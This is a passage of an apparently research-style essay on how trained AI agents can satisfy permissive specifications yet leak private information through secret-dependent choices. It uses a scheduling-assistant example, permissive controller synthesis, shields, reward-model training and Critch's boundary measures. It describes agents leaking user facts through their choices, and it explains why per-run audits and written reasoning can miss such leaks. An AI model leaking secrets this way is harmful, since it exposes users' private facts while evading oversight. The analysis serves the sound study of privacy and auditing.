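# Trained policies as refinements of permissive specifications, and choices that depend on secrets

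## The question and the concepts it needs

A specification describes how a system may behave. Engineers write specifications for programs, communication protocols and machines, and AI companies now write them for language models. Nearly all specifications forbid some behavior and require certain results, but in many situations they leave several acceptable actions, and the system has to take one. In an ordinary program, a programmer chooses which one, while in a trained system most of these choices are settled during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that scores well, and fine-tuning adjusts an existing model on further examples. Both produce one particular way of acting out of the many that the specification permits.

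Privacy can be lost at that point, because a system can take only permitted actions and still choose among them according to something private, so that anyone who watches its choices learns the private thing. Computer security has a theory of how specifications turn into implementations and what may leak in the process. A smaller body of work in AI safety tries to define the boundaries of people and other agents precisely enough that a machine could respect them. Researchers have also begun to measure what language-model agents reveal through their actions when they click, book and buy on a user's behalf.

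### A scheduling assistant with one secret

A scheduling assistant books meetings for a client. A supplier asks for an appointment, the client is equally free in the morning and the afternoon, and the assistant may offer either slot. The assistant also knows whether the client is in medical treatment, a single hidden bit that the supplier has no business knowing.

The example is only slightly simplified. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had language-model assistants with separate private calendars negotiate meeting times. They attached to each occupied slot a private reason that the assistants did not need for the task. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) start from a similar case and point out that deleting words such as "medical" from the messages may not hide the reason, because the remaining pattern of times can still reveal it.

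A *run*, which security researchers usually call a "trace", is one complete record of what a system received, held and did. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of all runs it can produce. A specification can then be the set of allowed runs, and a system meets it when every run of the system is in that set. With one bit and two slots, there are only four runs: treatment and morning, treatment and afternoon, no treatment and morning, no treatment and afternoon. The specification allows all four, so it is a *permissive specification*, one that leaves more than one action open in at least some situations.

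*Refinement* replaces a specification with a narrower one that allows only runs the original allowed. Programmers normally build software this way, starting from an abstract description and making it more concrete until a computer can execute it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for each situation. Once the assistant follows a particular policy, some of the four runs may become impossible, but no run that the specification forbade becomes possible. Every policy below is therefore a refinement of the same specification.

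| Policy | Runs that can occur | What the slot tells a supplier who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always morning | treatment–morning, no treatment–morning | Nothing |
| Fair coin | all four | Nothing |
| Telltale: morning exactly when the client is in treatment | treatment–morning, no treatment–afternoon | The bit, every time |
| Half-telltale: morning if in treatment, otherwise a fair coin | treatment–morning, no treatment–morning, no treatment–afternoon | Afternoon rules treatment out; morning makes it likelier |

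The telltale assistant offers only slots it is allowed to offer, so an auditor who checked its bookings against the specification one at a time would find no violations. Harmless policies are not typical either. If policies are classified only by which slots they can offer for each value of the bit, there are nine possibilities, and only three make the same slots available to both kinds of client.

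*Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) gives a one-line version of the problem, adapted from earlier work by Carroll Morgan. A program holds a hidden number h, and its specification includes the instruction to choose a visible number v. A programmer can satisfy this instruction by always setting v to zero, which reveals nothing about h. Setting v to the remainder of h after division by two also satisfies it, but reveals whether h is odd or even. Setting v equal to h satisfies it too, and reveals h completely.

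### Secrets, observers and boundaries

A *secret* is information that the policy can use, or that correlates with what it can use, and that a given *observer* should not learn. The observer sees the policy's actions but not the secret. Whether something is a secret depends on the observer. The client's doctor already knows about the treatment, so it doesn't need to be protected from the doctor. Whether a policy leaks a secret also depends on what the observer can see. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) gives the example of smart cards, which draw their electricity from the terminal that reads them. A program that is secure on an idealized computer may leak its data through the power it consumes. Similarly, if the supplier can see how long the assistant took to answer, the assistant's observable behavior includes that delay as well as the slot.

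The table also rests on a strong assumption about how much the observer knows about the policy. A supplier who receives a single morning offer from an unfamiliar assistant learns very little from it. But *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every observer knows the agent, the task and the candidate values of the secret. That seems the right default for commercial AI, because a supplier who deals with many clients of the same assistant, or who can rent the same model and experiment with it, could work out the rule.

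Some dependence on private facts is unavoidable. If the treatment took up every afternoon, any assistant that did its job would have to offer mornings, and the supplier might infer something from that. For this reason, He and colleagues divide what the agent knows about its user into what the task needs and what it does not, and compare situations that differ only in the latter. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) place a corresponding condition on the actions: every option open to the agent must complete the task, whatever the secret is. The scheduling example meets both conditions, since the client is equally free at both times. Here, a *secret-dependent choice* is a choice among permitted actions that varies with the secret.

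*Noninterference* requires that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the usual way to show that it holds, which is to compare two executions that differ only in their confidential input and show that an attacker could not tell them apart. If the policy involves chance, the comparison must also cover frequencies. Suppose one client in ten is in treatment, and the assistant offers the morning to 90 percent of the clients in treatment and 10 percent of the others. All four runs can still occur, as with the fair coin, but a supplier who receives a morning offer should now raise the estimated chance that the client is in treatment from 10 percent to 50 percent.

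AI safety researchers approach the same matter through the idea of a *boundary*, the interface that separates the inside of a person or other agent from its surroundings. Cell membranes and fences around yards are examples. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the boundary into a passive part, roughly the agent's perceptions, and an active part, roughly its actions. *Infiltration* is information that gets in other than through the perceptions, and *exfiltration* is information that gets out other than through the actions. Critch also proposes measures for both. Exfiltration is the concept relevant to secrets, and *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a shorter exposition of the idea, links it to privacy. The client's medical condition lies inside the client's boundary. When the supplier infers it from a time slot, that information has crossed the boundary even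 though the client told the supplier nothing.

The client did tell the assistant, or at least let it see the calendar, but Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Two paramecia (single-celled organisms) sometimes open up and exchange DNA. Each does so according to its own decision rule, Critch's counterpart of a policy, so the exchange violates neither boundary. Confiding in an assistant likewise crosses the client's boundary without violating it, but the supplier's discovery is a violation unless the client had agreed to it. If the client had allowed the assistant to mention the treatment, noninterference would still fail, but nobody would have been wronged. Noninterference is therefore a good stand-in for respect for the client's boundary only for information that the client has not agreed to release.

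### The argument

With these terms the argument takes five steps. Each comes with the condition under which it would be false.

1. *Useful specifications are permissive.* This is false if developers can fix the right action for every situation in advance and still have a system worth using.
2. *Training picks one policy from what is permitted.* This is false if a trained system has no settled tendencies of its own in the situations where the specification leaves a choice.
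3. *The pick can depend on a secret.* This is false if nothing available to the policy carries any trace of the secret, or if training reliably removes the dependence.
4. *Respect for a boundary is a condition on how runs compare, not on each run.* This is false if one complete record could show whether the system respected the boundary, without any knowledge of what it would have done had the secret been different.
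5. *So meeting the specification run by run does not secure respect for the boundary.* Given the other four, this is false only if narrowing a specification could never make an observer better informed.

The argument assumes a system that always stays within its specification, which the developers do not have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public specification for its language models, acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect that specification. Outright violations are a separate problem, and the argument would still apply if there were none.

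OpenAI's specification also shows permissiveness in practice. It has a fairly small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can override. For gray areas it offers considerations to weigh rather than a single mechanical rule. OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", which is close to how a computer scientist would describe a specification that awaits refinement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which several OpenAI models gave very different responses that all passed a check against that specification. Those cases illustrate permissiveness. In many others the models disagreed because principles in the specification contradicted each other, which is different from leaving a choice open.

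Premise 2 is close to true by definition, because even an assistant that flips a coin is following one policy. Its substantive point is that no one at the company has to decide that clients in treatment get mornings, or even notice that the assistant has this habit. OpenAI notes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in situations unlike those it was trained on.

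The third premise is a claim about what is possible, and the telltale assistant is enough to establish it in theory. Ordinary training signals do little to rule it out. For example, a reward that depends only on whether the meeting gets booked is the same for all four policies in the table. He and colleagues show more generally that if a reward covers only part of what the observer sees, a policy that leaks through the uncovered part can receive exactly the same reward as one that keeps the secret. This means the reward may fail to discourage leaking, which is a weaker claim than that it encourages leaking. Shahriar and colleagues provide evidence that this happens in practice. They let web-browsing agents read a private fact on one site and then choose among options on another. In 61.1 percent of 7,630 sessions, the agents picked the option that matched the fact, although an equally good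 general option was always available.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the scheduling example shows why that premise holds. When the client is in treatment, the telltale assistant offers the morning, but so does an assistant that always offers the morning. When the client is not in treatment, the telltale assistant offers the afternoon, but so does an assistant that always offers the afternoon. Each of the telltale assistant's runs could therefore come from some harmless assistant, so someone who judges runs one at a time cannot condemn it without also condemning a harmless one. Security theorists call requirements on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*, and Sabelfeld and Myers describe confidentiality as a property of all the possible executions taken together. Shahriar and colleagues apply the same idea in their measurements. They count a leak whenever an agent's action matches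 its secret in a session, but they say that a channel exists only if the distribution of actions over many sessions depends on the secret, since a single match may reflect a fixed preference.

A record of one run cannot establish that the assistant's choice depends on the secret, even if it includes the reasoning that language models often write out. A sentence such as "the client is in treatment, so I will propose the morning" is good evidence that the assistant would have acted differently for a client who was not in treatment. But how it would have acted is a fact about another run, and the assistant might have found some other reason to propose the morning in that run too, in which case the supplier learns nothing from the proposal. A model may also write nothing of the kind while its choices follow the secret closely.

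The conclusion matters for any safety proposal that scores behavior one run at a time. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes a prominent one, the "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" of the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. It holds that there are humanly understandable features of finite trajectories (here called runs) such that keeping all of them near zero would make it very likely that humanity survives. Dalrymple is optimistic about this largely because of the work to formalize boundaries. The hypothesis may be right about survival, but the scheduling example shows how the same approach can fail to protect secrets. If the features are near zero for the assistant that always offers the morning and for the one that always offers the afternoon, they are near zero for the telltale assistant too, unless the description of a trajectory includes what the system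 would have done with the other value of the bit.

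## Permissive specifications and the policy that training picks

The first two premises are that useful specifications are permissive and that training picks one policy from those they permit. Control engineers, who program robots, vehicles and industrial machines, can check both directly. A computer can often calculate everything that one of their specifications permits, and a learning algorithm can then search within that set. A language model's specification is a document in ordinary prose, so nobody can do this calculation for it, and the evidence for language models is less direct.

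### Sets of allowed actions

Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, treat a controller and its environment as two players in a game. Which player acts depends on the state, and chance helps determine the next state. They call a policy a *strategy*. A *multi-strategy* gives the controller a non-empty set of allowed actions in each state, and a strategy is *compliant* if it takes only actions from these sets. The multi-strategy is *sound* for a required property if every compliant strategy has that property, whatever the environment does.

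In one of their examples, a robot must reach a goal in at most five moves on average, while a second robot sometimes gets in its way. Going south first and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east first and then south takes five. Both routes meet the requirement, so a sound multi-strategy can allow either first move. It has to forbid only one move on the whole map, and it can allow that one too if the limit is 16 moves instead of five.

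Engineers want this freedom because an action may become unavailable while the machine is running, or someone may add a constraint later. A controller with several approved actions can then adjust without a new proof. Dräger and colleagues therefore look for the most permissive multi-strategy that is still sound. They attach a penalty to each action that a multi-strategy forbids, and call a sound multi-strategy *optimally permissive* if no other sound one has a lower total penalty.

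The scheduling assistant fits this scheme. Its two states are "client in treatment" and "client not in treatment", and the required property is that the meeting is in a free slot. The multi-strategy that allows both slots in both states is sound and forbids nothing, so all four policies in the earlier table, including the telltale one, comply with it.

### Learning inside the allowed set

A multi-strategy leaves the final choice of action open. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) use reinforcement learning to make that choice. Their method is meant for machines such as self-driving cars, which must always keep to the correct lane and never run a red light, but should also suit an operator whose preferences nobody has written down. Engineers write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators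 such as "always" and "eventually". The machine learns about the preferences only through a numerical reward after each action.

Wen and colleagues compare strategies by the runs they can produce. One strategy includes another if it can produce every run that the other can, which makes the other a refinement of it. A strategy is permissive if it always satisfies the rules and includes every rule-abiding strategy that looks only at the current state. It is *maximally permissive* if it includes every rule-abiding strategy, even those that depend on what happened earlier. The method then has four steps:

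1. Compute a permissive strategy from the rules, and a maximally permissive one if possible.
2. Delete from the game every move that this strategy forbids. Every run of the reduced game satisfies the rules, so there is nothing left to check.
3. Let a reinforcement learning algorithm play the reduced game until it finds the strategy that earns the most against the least favorable environment.
4. Translate that strategy back into the original game.

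The second step guarantees compliance for any reward, because the learner never gets a move that would break a rule. Finding the best rule-abiding strategy is harder. If the permissive strategy is maximal, the reduced game still contains the best rule-abiding strategy, and Wen and colleagues prove that the method finds it for a simple class of safety rules ("something bad never happens"). For rules of the form "something good eventually happens", a maximally permissive strategy may not exist. Suppose a robot may wait or leave, and must eventually leave. A strategy that allows ten waits is correct, and one that allows eleven is also correct and more permissive. Any limit can be raised in this way, but removing the limit would let the robot wait forever, which breaks the rule.

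Wen and colleagues tested the method on two robots that take turns moving around a small grid. On a 3-by-3 grid, one robot had to avoid the other and keep returning to either of two cells. It earned a point whenever it stood diagonal to the other robot, and since later points counted for less, no strategy could score above 10. The researchers computed a series of permissive strategies, each of which let the robot stay away from the two cells for longer than the one before. The learned strategy scored 8.09 after about 10 seconds of learning under the tightest limit, and 9.86 after 276 seconds under the loosest. Narrowing the robot's options in advance thus lowered its score by about 18 percent and eliminated nearly all of the learning time.

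The rules contain nothing about diagonals. Someone who knew only the rules could be sure that the robots would not collide, but could not have predicted where the trained robot would go, because that depended on the reward. The permissive strategy can allow several moves in a state, but the learned strategy always takes the one with the highest learned value. When two moves earn exactly the same, a detail that nobody thought about, such as the order in which the program lists the moves, may determine which one the robot takes.

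### Shields

A shield enforces the allowed set while the agent is running. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes two kinds. A pre-shield gives the learning agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield sits between the agent and its environment and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. To compute which actions are safe, an algorithm starts from the states that violate the rules and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment could force a violation no matter what the agent does, until it finds no more. The shield then permits any action that is certain to keep the agent out of those states, and the permitted actions together amount to a multi-strategy.

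The review demonstrates the effect with a simulated delivery drone and a second drone that tries to hit it. An agent without a shield, which lost reward for collisions, collided many times before it learned to avoid them. It eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded agent, which never collided and learned in a fraction of the time.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. A shield can keep a vehicle out of every state that its model labels "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognizes an obstacle. Current methods handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Engineers also rarely know the exact probability that an action succeeds. To address this, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, construct multi-strategies that are sound for every probability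 within a stated interval. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 65 percent, and can take either a fast, risky action or a more cautious one. With an uncertainty of 10 percentage points either way, only the fast action is acceptable, but with 5 points both are.

Even with this extra caution, the multi-strategies kept between 67 and 99.98 percent of the available actions in states where there was a choice, across 12 test cases from four domains, including aircraft collision avoidance and warehouse navigation. A single policy, which keeps one action in each such state, kept 24 to 50 percent.

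These figures support premise 1, but they also show where it could fail. In every test case a single fixed policy satisfied the requirement, so for small, well-understood tasks developers can fix every action in advance. They would give up the ability to adapt later, and they would still have the original problem, because someone or some program has to pick the policy. A program that ignores privacy could just as easily pick one whose actions reveal a secret.

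Shields alone don't prevent this. By design, a shield doesn't change the behavior of an agent that takes only safe actions. Designers also simplify the shield's model by leaving out features that don't matter for safety, such as the temperature in the drone example. A shield that prevents double bookings in a calendar doesn't need the client's medical status, so its designers would probably leave that out too, even if the agent can see it. The shield then couldn't detect that the agent's choice of slot depends on that status.

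### Specifications written as principles

Language models have no list of allowed responses. Instead, developers write principles, and annotators, who may be people or other models, compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often principles settle such comparisons. They used two public datasets of human judgments about safety and a list of 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o which response fit each principle better, or whether neither did. The principles are in consensus if at least one favors a response and none favors the other. They conflict if two favor different responses, and are indifferent if none favors either.

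The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Indifference also leaves the annotator free to choose, so the principles failed to settle those cases as well as the conflicts. The exact share depends on the list of principles and on GPT-4o's reading of it, but Buyl and colleagues give a reason to doubt that better drafting would remove the problem. Adding principles reduces indifference but tends to create conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered.

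Conflicting principles may permit several responses or none. A multi-strategy must allow at least one action in every state, but a document allows none where two of its strict rules contradict each other, so no policy can refine it in that situation. If the principles are considerations to weigh, several responses may be acceptable. Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest how common each case is. When five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five responses passed a check against the company's specification in 17.9 percent of scenarios, and all five failed in 5.1 percent. In one scenario where all passed, a user wanted instructions for building self-defense tools. Every model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others offered nothing more.

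Strong disagreement between models usually involves a failed check, and only about one case in five is clean evidence of permissiveness. The scenarios deliberately set values against each other, which probably makes failures more common than in ordinary use. The boundary of the permitted set is also unclear, since any two of the three AI judges that checked the responses agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time.

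What does training do with the cases that the principles leave open? In the usual method, developers train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices. They then train the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, typically the version from before this stage. For any two responses *a* and *b* to the same prompt, the policy that balances these two aims best satisfies

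π(a) / π(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / λ)

where π is the trained model's probability for a response, π_ref is the reference model's, r is the reward, and λ is the weight on staying close. If the two responses earn the same reward, the last factor is one, and the trained model favors *a* over *b* exactly as strongly as the reference model did. The habits of earlier training then survive untouched wherever the reward is indifferent.

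Real training only approximates this optimum, but Buyl and colleagues found something similar. They ranked the 21 principles by how often each prevailed in conflicts, and compared the human annotators' ranking with the models'. On Anthropic's dataset, reward models trained on the human judgments ordered 14 to 21 percent of principle pairs differently from the annotators. For the language model Llama-3 8B, the figure was 69 percent before training with such a reward model and 71 percent after. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 39 to 44 percent. These changes are within the margin of error, so training had no clear effect on how the models resolved conflicts. This supports premise 2, since the models' priorities came from neither the principles nor the annotators. The study doesn't show where those priorities did come from, and it measured them indirectly, by having the models choose between two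 existing responses instead of writing their own.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this difference matters. Faced with an unclear request, a model may ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer a limited alternative. Several of these may be consistent with its principles, and which one it favors depends on the probabilities it assigns to its own responses. A dataset of fixed response pairs doesn't sample from those probabilities. Razeghi shows that the average misalignment score in an audit of fixed responses differs from the average in deployment by at most twice the maximum score times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of responses in the audit and in deployment. (If scores are never negative, the factor of two is unnecessary.) For free text, this distance will usually be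 close to its maximum of one, because two sources rarely produce the same paragraph, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

Razeghi offers a conceptual argument and no experiment, but seems right that finding out which permitted option a model has settled on requires sampling the model's own outputs. Scoring each output separately is still not enough, because the telltale assistant would pass. The auditor has to compare how often each slot comes up for different clients.

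### When a trained policy is a refinement

A trained policy refines its specification if the specification allows every run that the policy can produce with nonzero probability. The method of Wen and colleagues ensures this, and so does a shield with absolute guarantees, as long as the model of the environment is correct.

Probabilistic shields give a weaker guarantee, because an agent can break the requirement even when the shield permits each of its actions. The review describes a task in which the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10 percent. Any policy that takes a certain risky action at most once meets the requirement. At each step, the shield permits the risky action if the agent could still meet the requirement by playing safe from then on. This is true at every step, so the agent may take the risk every time and break the requirement. Soundness in the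 sense of Dräger and colleagues rules this out, because every compliant strategy must meet the requirement as a whole. But the review notes that permissive policies that are sound in this sense tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

Reward alone does not guarantee a refinement. Wen and colleagues give an example in which a machine must eventually leave a state but earns reward for staying there. A learner that only maximizes reward will never leave. A penalty for breaking the rule wouldn't help, because at no point has the machine definitely broken it. Reward alone doesn't guarantee a refinement for language models either. The last factor in the formula for language models is never zero, however low the reward for a forbidden response, so training makes the response rarer without ruling it out. A language model is therefore a refinement in the strict sense only if a filter removes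 the forbidden responses or the developers decide to ignore runs below a certain probability.

The reward may also favor a response that the principles rule out. When the 21 principles were in consensus, the human annotators in Anthropic's dataset chose against that consensus 28.9 percent of the time. They weren't disobeying the principles, because they had not seen this list, but reward models trained on their choices also went against the consensus in 21 to 23 percent of cases. A language model that earns a high score from such a reward model will sometimes do so by giving responses outside the set that the principles allow.

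Chance also complicates the definition in the other direction. The assistant that offers the morning to 90 percent of clients in treatment and 10 percent of the others is only trivially a refinement, because it has removed no runs. Training can therefore change what an assistant reveals without removing any options.

Specifications can also limit probabilities. Dräger and colleagues let a multi-strategy choose the set of allowed actions at random. In one of their examples, it allows the robot only south with a probability of 30 percent, only east with 20 percent, and both with 50 percent. Under any compliant strategy, the robot then goes south between 30 and 80 percent of the time. If the same limits applied to the scheduling assistant, with the morning in place of south, the chance of a morning offer could differ between clients in treatment and other clients by at most 50 percentage points.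 If the multi-strategy instead allowed only the morning half the time and only the afternoon the other half, the fair coin would be the only compliant policy.

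## What it means for behavior to respect a boundary

Engineers can sometimes calculate whether a trained policy stays within its specification. To calculate whether it respects a client's boundary, they would also need to know exactly where the boundary is and what counts as crossing it. Critch's definitions in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* are precise enough for this, at least in small examples.

### Critch's model

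Critch treats the world as a series of complete states, each of which depends only on the state before it and on chance. To describe a person or another living system, Critch divides every state into four parts:

- *Viscera* (V): the inside of the system, such as a person's thoughts and organs.
- *Active boundary* (A): the features of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, such as speech and movement.
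- *Passive boundary* (P): the features of the boundary that the surroundings mainly control, such as the light that falls on the eyes.
- *Environment* (E): everything else.

These parts need not be separate regions of space, but together they must account for the whole state. Two quantities then measure the information that gets past the boundary, one for each direction:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

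Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits that Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. The subscript t marks the present moment, and t+1 the next one.

Infiltration is therefore how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of a person's next thoughts and actions, beyond what their present thoughts, actions and perceptions already allow. Exfiltration is how much knowing a person's present inner state improves a prediction of their surroundings, beyond what the present surroundings and the person's perceptions and actions already allow. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives everyday examples of both. Light reaches the brain through the eyes, so it doesn't infiltrate, but a virus in the air can infiltrate by affecting someone in ways that bypass the senses. People normally influence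 the world through their words and actions, but their brain waves also spread into the space around them, which is a small exfiltration.

The symbol φ stands for a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, and Agg stands for a way of combining the values from all the moments in a history. Critch suggests an average, an average that gives later moments less weight, or the maximum. If one bit of a secret escapes once in a thousand steps, the plain average is 0.001 bits, while the maximum and the sum are both 1 bit. A secret has to escape only once to be lost, so the plain average is a poor choice here.

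Critch connects infiltration with autonomy through the *decision rule*, which maps a system's viscera, actions and perceptions to probabilities for its next viscera and actions. Since the environment is not an input, a decision rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch also requires that a living system's decisions keep the system going, including its boundary and decision rule.

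### A leak with zero exfiltration

Suppose the client willingly tells the assistant about the medical treatment, and the telltale assistant passes this on by offering the supplier a morning slot. Exfiltration is zero under both natural ways of drawing the client's boundary.

If the boundary encloses only the client, the assistant and the supplier are both part of the environment. The client told the assistant the secret in words, so the information left through the active boundary. The environment then already contains the secret, so the client's inner state adds nothing to a prediction of the slot, and exfiltration is zero. If the boundary also encloses the assistant, on the grounds that it acts on the client's behalf, the offer is an action of the enclosed system. Exfiltration excludes whatever an observer could learn from actions, so it is zero in this case too.

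Critch's measures compare one inside with one outside, but this leak involves three parties: a client with a secret, an agent permitted to know it, and a supplier who observes without that permission. The client agreed to share information about the secret with the agent, but not with the supplier. Any measure of the leak to the supplier has to separate the supplier from the rest of the environment and quantify how much the supplier's observations reveal about the secret.

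Under some definitions, an exfiltration is not a boundary violation, even if these measures detect it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* notes that people don't want others to read their minds, but defines a boundary violation as infiltration alone.

### Rules for runs, sets of runs and probabilities

A developer who wants to protect the client's secret from the supplier could write three kinds of rule.

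The first kind of rule applies to single runs. An example is "Never open the client's file", which an auditor can check one run at a time from a log of the assistant's actions. This rule protects the secret if the file is the only source of information about the treatment. But the assistant may notice a weekly trip to a clinic in the calendar and behave exactly like the telltale assistant without opening the file. Another assistant may break the rule by opening the file to look up a phone number, but reveal nothing because it then offers the morning to everyone.

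The second kind, such as "the possible offers are the same whatever the secret", applies to sets of runs. To check it, an auditor has to compare what can happen to clients in treatment with what can happen to other clients.

The third kind, such as "offers carry zero bits about the secret", applies to probabilities, so the auditor has to compare how often each offer occurs. The table compares the second and third kinds, assuming that half of all clients are in treatment.

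| Policy | Same possible offers for both kinds of client? | Information that one offer carries |
|---|---|---|
| Always morning | Yes | 0 bits |
| Fair coin | Yes | 0 bits |
| Nine in ten: morning for 90 percent of clients in treatment and 10 percent of others | Yes | 0.531 bits |
| Half-telltale: morning if in treatment, otherwise a fair coin | No | 0.311 bits |
| Telltale | No | 1 bit |

The nine-in-ten assistant meets the second rule and the half-telltale assistant breaks it, but the nine-in-ten assistant reveals more on average. A rule based only on which offers are possible, and not on how likely they are, can therefore rank two policies in the wrong order.

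A short formula gives the figures for the policies that treat the two values of the secret symmetrically. Say that the slot "matches" the secret when a client in treatment gets the morning or another client gets the afternoon, and let p be the probability of a match. Before the offer, the supplier is completely uncertain about a fair bit, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. After the offer, the supplier can guess the secret from the slot and be right with probability p. The uncertainty that remains is

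H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

so the offer carries

I = 1 − H(p)

bits. At p = 0.5 the slot is no better than a coin flip, H is 1, and the supplier learns 0 bits. At p = 0.9, H is 0.469 and the supplier learns 0.531 bits. At p = 1 nothing remains uncertain, and the supplier learns the whole bit. The same is true at p = 0, since a slot that never matches is just as informative as one that always does.

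These figures are for one offer. If the nine-in-ten assistant chooses independently each time, two offers to the same supplier together reveal 0.742 bits about the secret, and a long series reveals it almost completely.

The figures also depend on how common the secret is. If only one client in ten is in treatment, a single offer from the nine-in-ten assistant carries 0.211 bits. That is almost half of the supplier's initial uncertainty of 0.469 bits, even though it is much lower than 0.531. An auditor who tests the assistant only on clients in treatment will measure zero bits for every policy, because the secret is the same for all of them.

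A true zero is more robust than other values. As long as both kinds of client occur, zero bits means that both get each slot at the same rate, no matter how common treatment is. This makes zero an attractive standard, but a fragile one, because removing options from a system can break rules of the second and third kinds, though never the first.

### Consent, persuasion and necessary use

Zero dependence is sometimes the wrong standard. When the two paramecia in Critch's example exchange DNA by consent, infiltration and exfiltration are both positive, but neither organism violates the other's boundary.

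*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposes to define an agent's safety as the preservation of its boundary. Discussion of the post raised a harder case. A cell generally lets viruses in, just as it lets in nutrients, so the viruses don't have to break through its membrane. The definition must therefore distinguish a virus from a nutrient without referring to what the cell prefers. Critch's requirement that a living system perpetuate itself suggests a way to do this, because a virus takes over the cell's machinery and the old decision rule soon stops describing the cell, while a nutrient helps the rule to continue. This doesn't carry over to privacy, since a client whose supplier finds out about the treatment may go on making decisions exactly as before, whether or not the client had agreed to the discovery.

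Persuasion causes the opposite problem. Infiltration excludes any influence that arrives through perception, so a persuader who works entirely through what a person sees and hears produces zero infiltration, however harmful the result. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objected that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses helps little.

Dalrymple, who wants to use boundaries in AI safety, accepts part of this. In the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple proposes that an action pierces a boundary if it makes the abstract model of that boundary less accurate than it would otherwise be. Ordinary speech doesn't, since the model already includes hearing. Pouring concrete around an occupied house probably does, because in the model people can walk to nearby streets. Destroying someone's food supply almost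 surely doesn't, so Dalrymple would add a few positive goals such as clean water and food. Dalrymple says only "maybe" about advertisements. An unprecedented superstimulus would pierce the boundary, but familiar advertising, which Dalrymple thinks is already pretty bad, would not. Dalrymple calls this a weak point of the concept and suggests further rules against psychological harm, including one that would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

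A persuader may also exploit a secret without revealing it. For example, a sales agent might learn from a medical file when a customer is most exhausted, and call at that hour. No third party learns anything, and the customer may never find out why the calls come when they do. The wrong is in how the agent uses the information, so the relevant output is the timing of the calls, and a suitable rule would require that this timing not depend on the customer's health. Such a rule would not protect against a message that works on everyone, because that message doesn't depend on anyone's secret.

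A general ban on using secrets would be just as bad. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to every patient with an infection reveals nothing about anyone's allergies, but will eventually kill someone. To respect the patient, the doctor must let the prescription depend on whether the patient is allergic, which is private. The pharmacist who fills it may then infer the allergy, and patients accept this as part of treatment. But the patient's employer should be able to infer from a sick note only that the patient can't work. How the doctor may use a patient's secrets depends on who will see the result.

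This suggests a more precise standard for disclosure. Let S be the secret, O everything that a particular observer sees, and R whatever the secret-holder has agreed that this observer may learn. The agent respects the agreement if

I(S; O | R) = 0

which means that the observer learns nothing about the secret beyond what the holder released. Suppose the client lets the supplier know about the treatment but not about the illness. The assistant may then offer mornings to clients in treatment and afternoons to others. But among clients in treatment, those with cancer must get each slot as often as those with kidney disease. If the client releases nothing, R is empty and the standard reduces to zero bits. He and colleagues, whose work separates the private facts that a task needs from those it doesn't, draw a similar line by necessity instead of consent.

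The standard needs a secret-holder, an observer, and a separate agent. Without a secret-holder, nobody specifies what R contains. Without an observer, the doctor's prescription and a leak to the employer look the same, since both depend on the diagnosis. If the agent counts as part of the secret-holder or of the outside world, the leak goes undetected, as it did with Critch's measures.

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* argues that any definition of a boundary is either so narrow that it leaves easy ways to hurt someone without piercing anything, or so broad that people's boundaries overlap and everyone always needs everyone else's implied consent, which makes the boundary useless. Another commenter correctly replied that this was asserted without proof, but the objection to broad definitions seems about right for secrets. Consent determines what the observer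 may learn, and the information measure only checks whether the observer has learned more than that. The check is still useful, but an agent able to talk clients into consenting could meet the standard while defeating its purpose.

### What Dalrymple wants from boundaries

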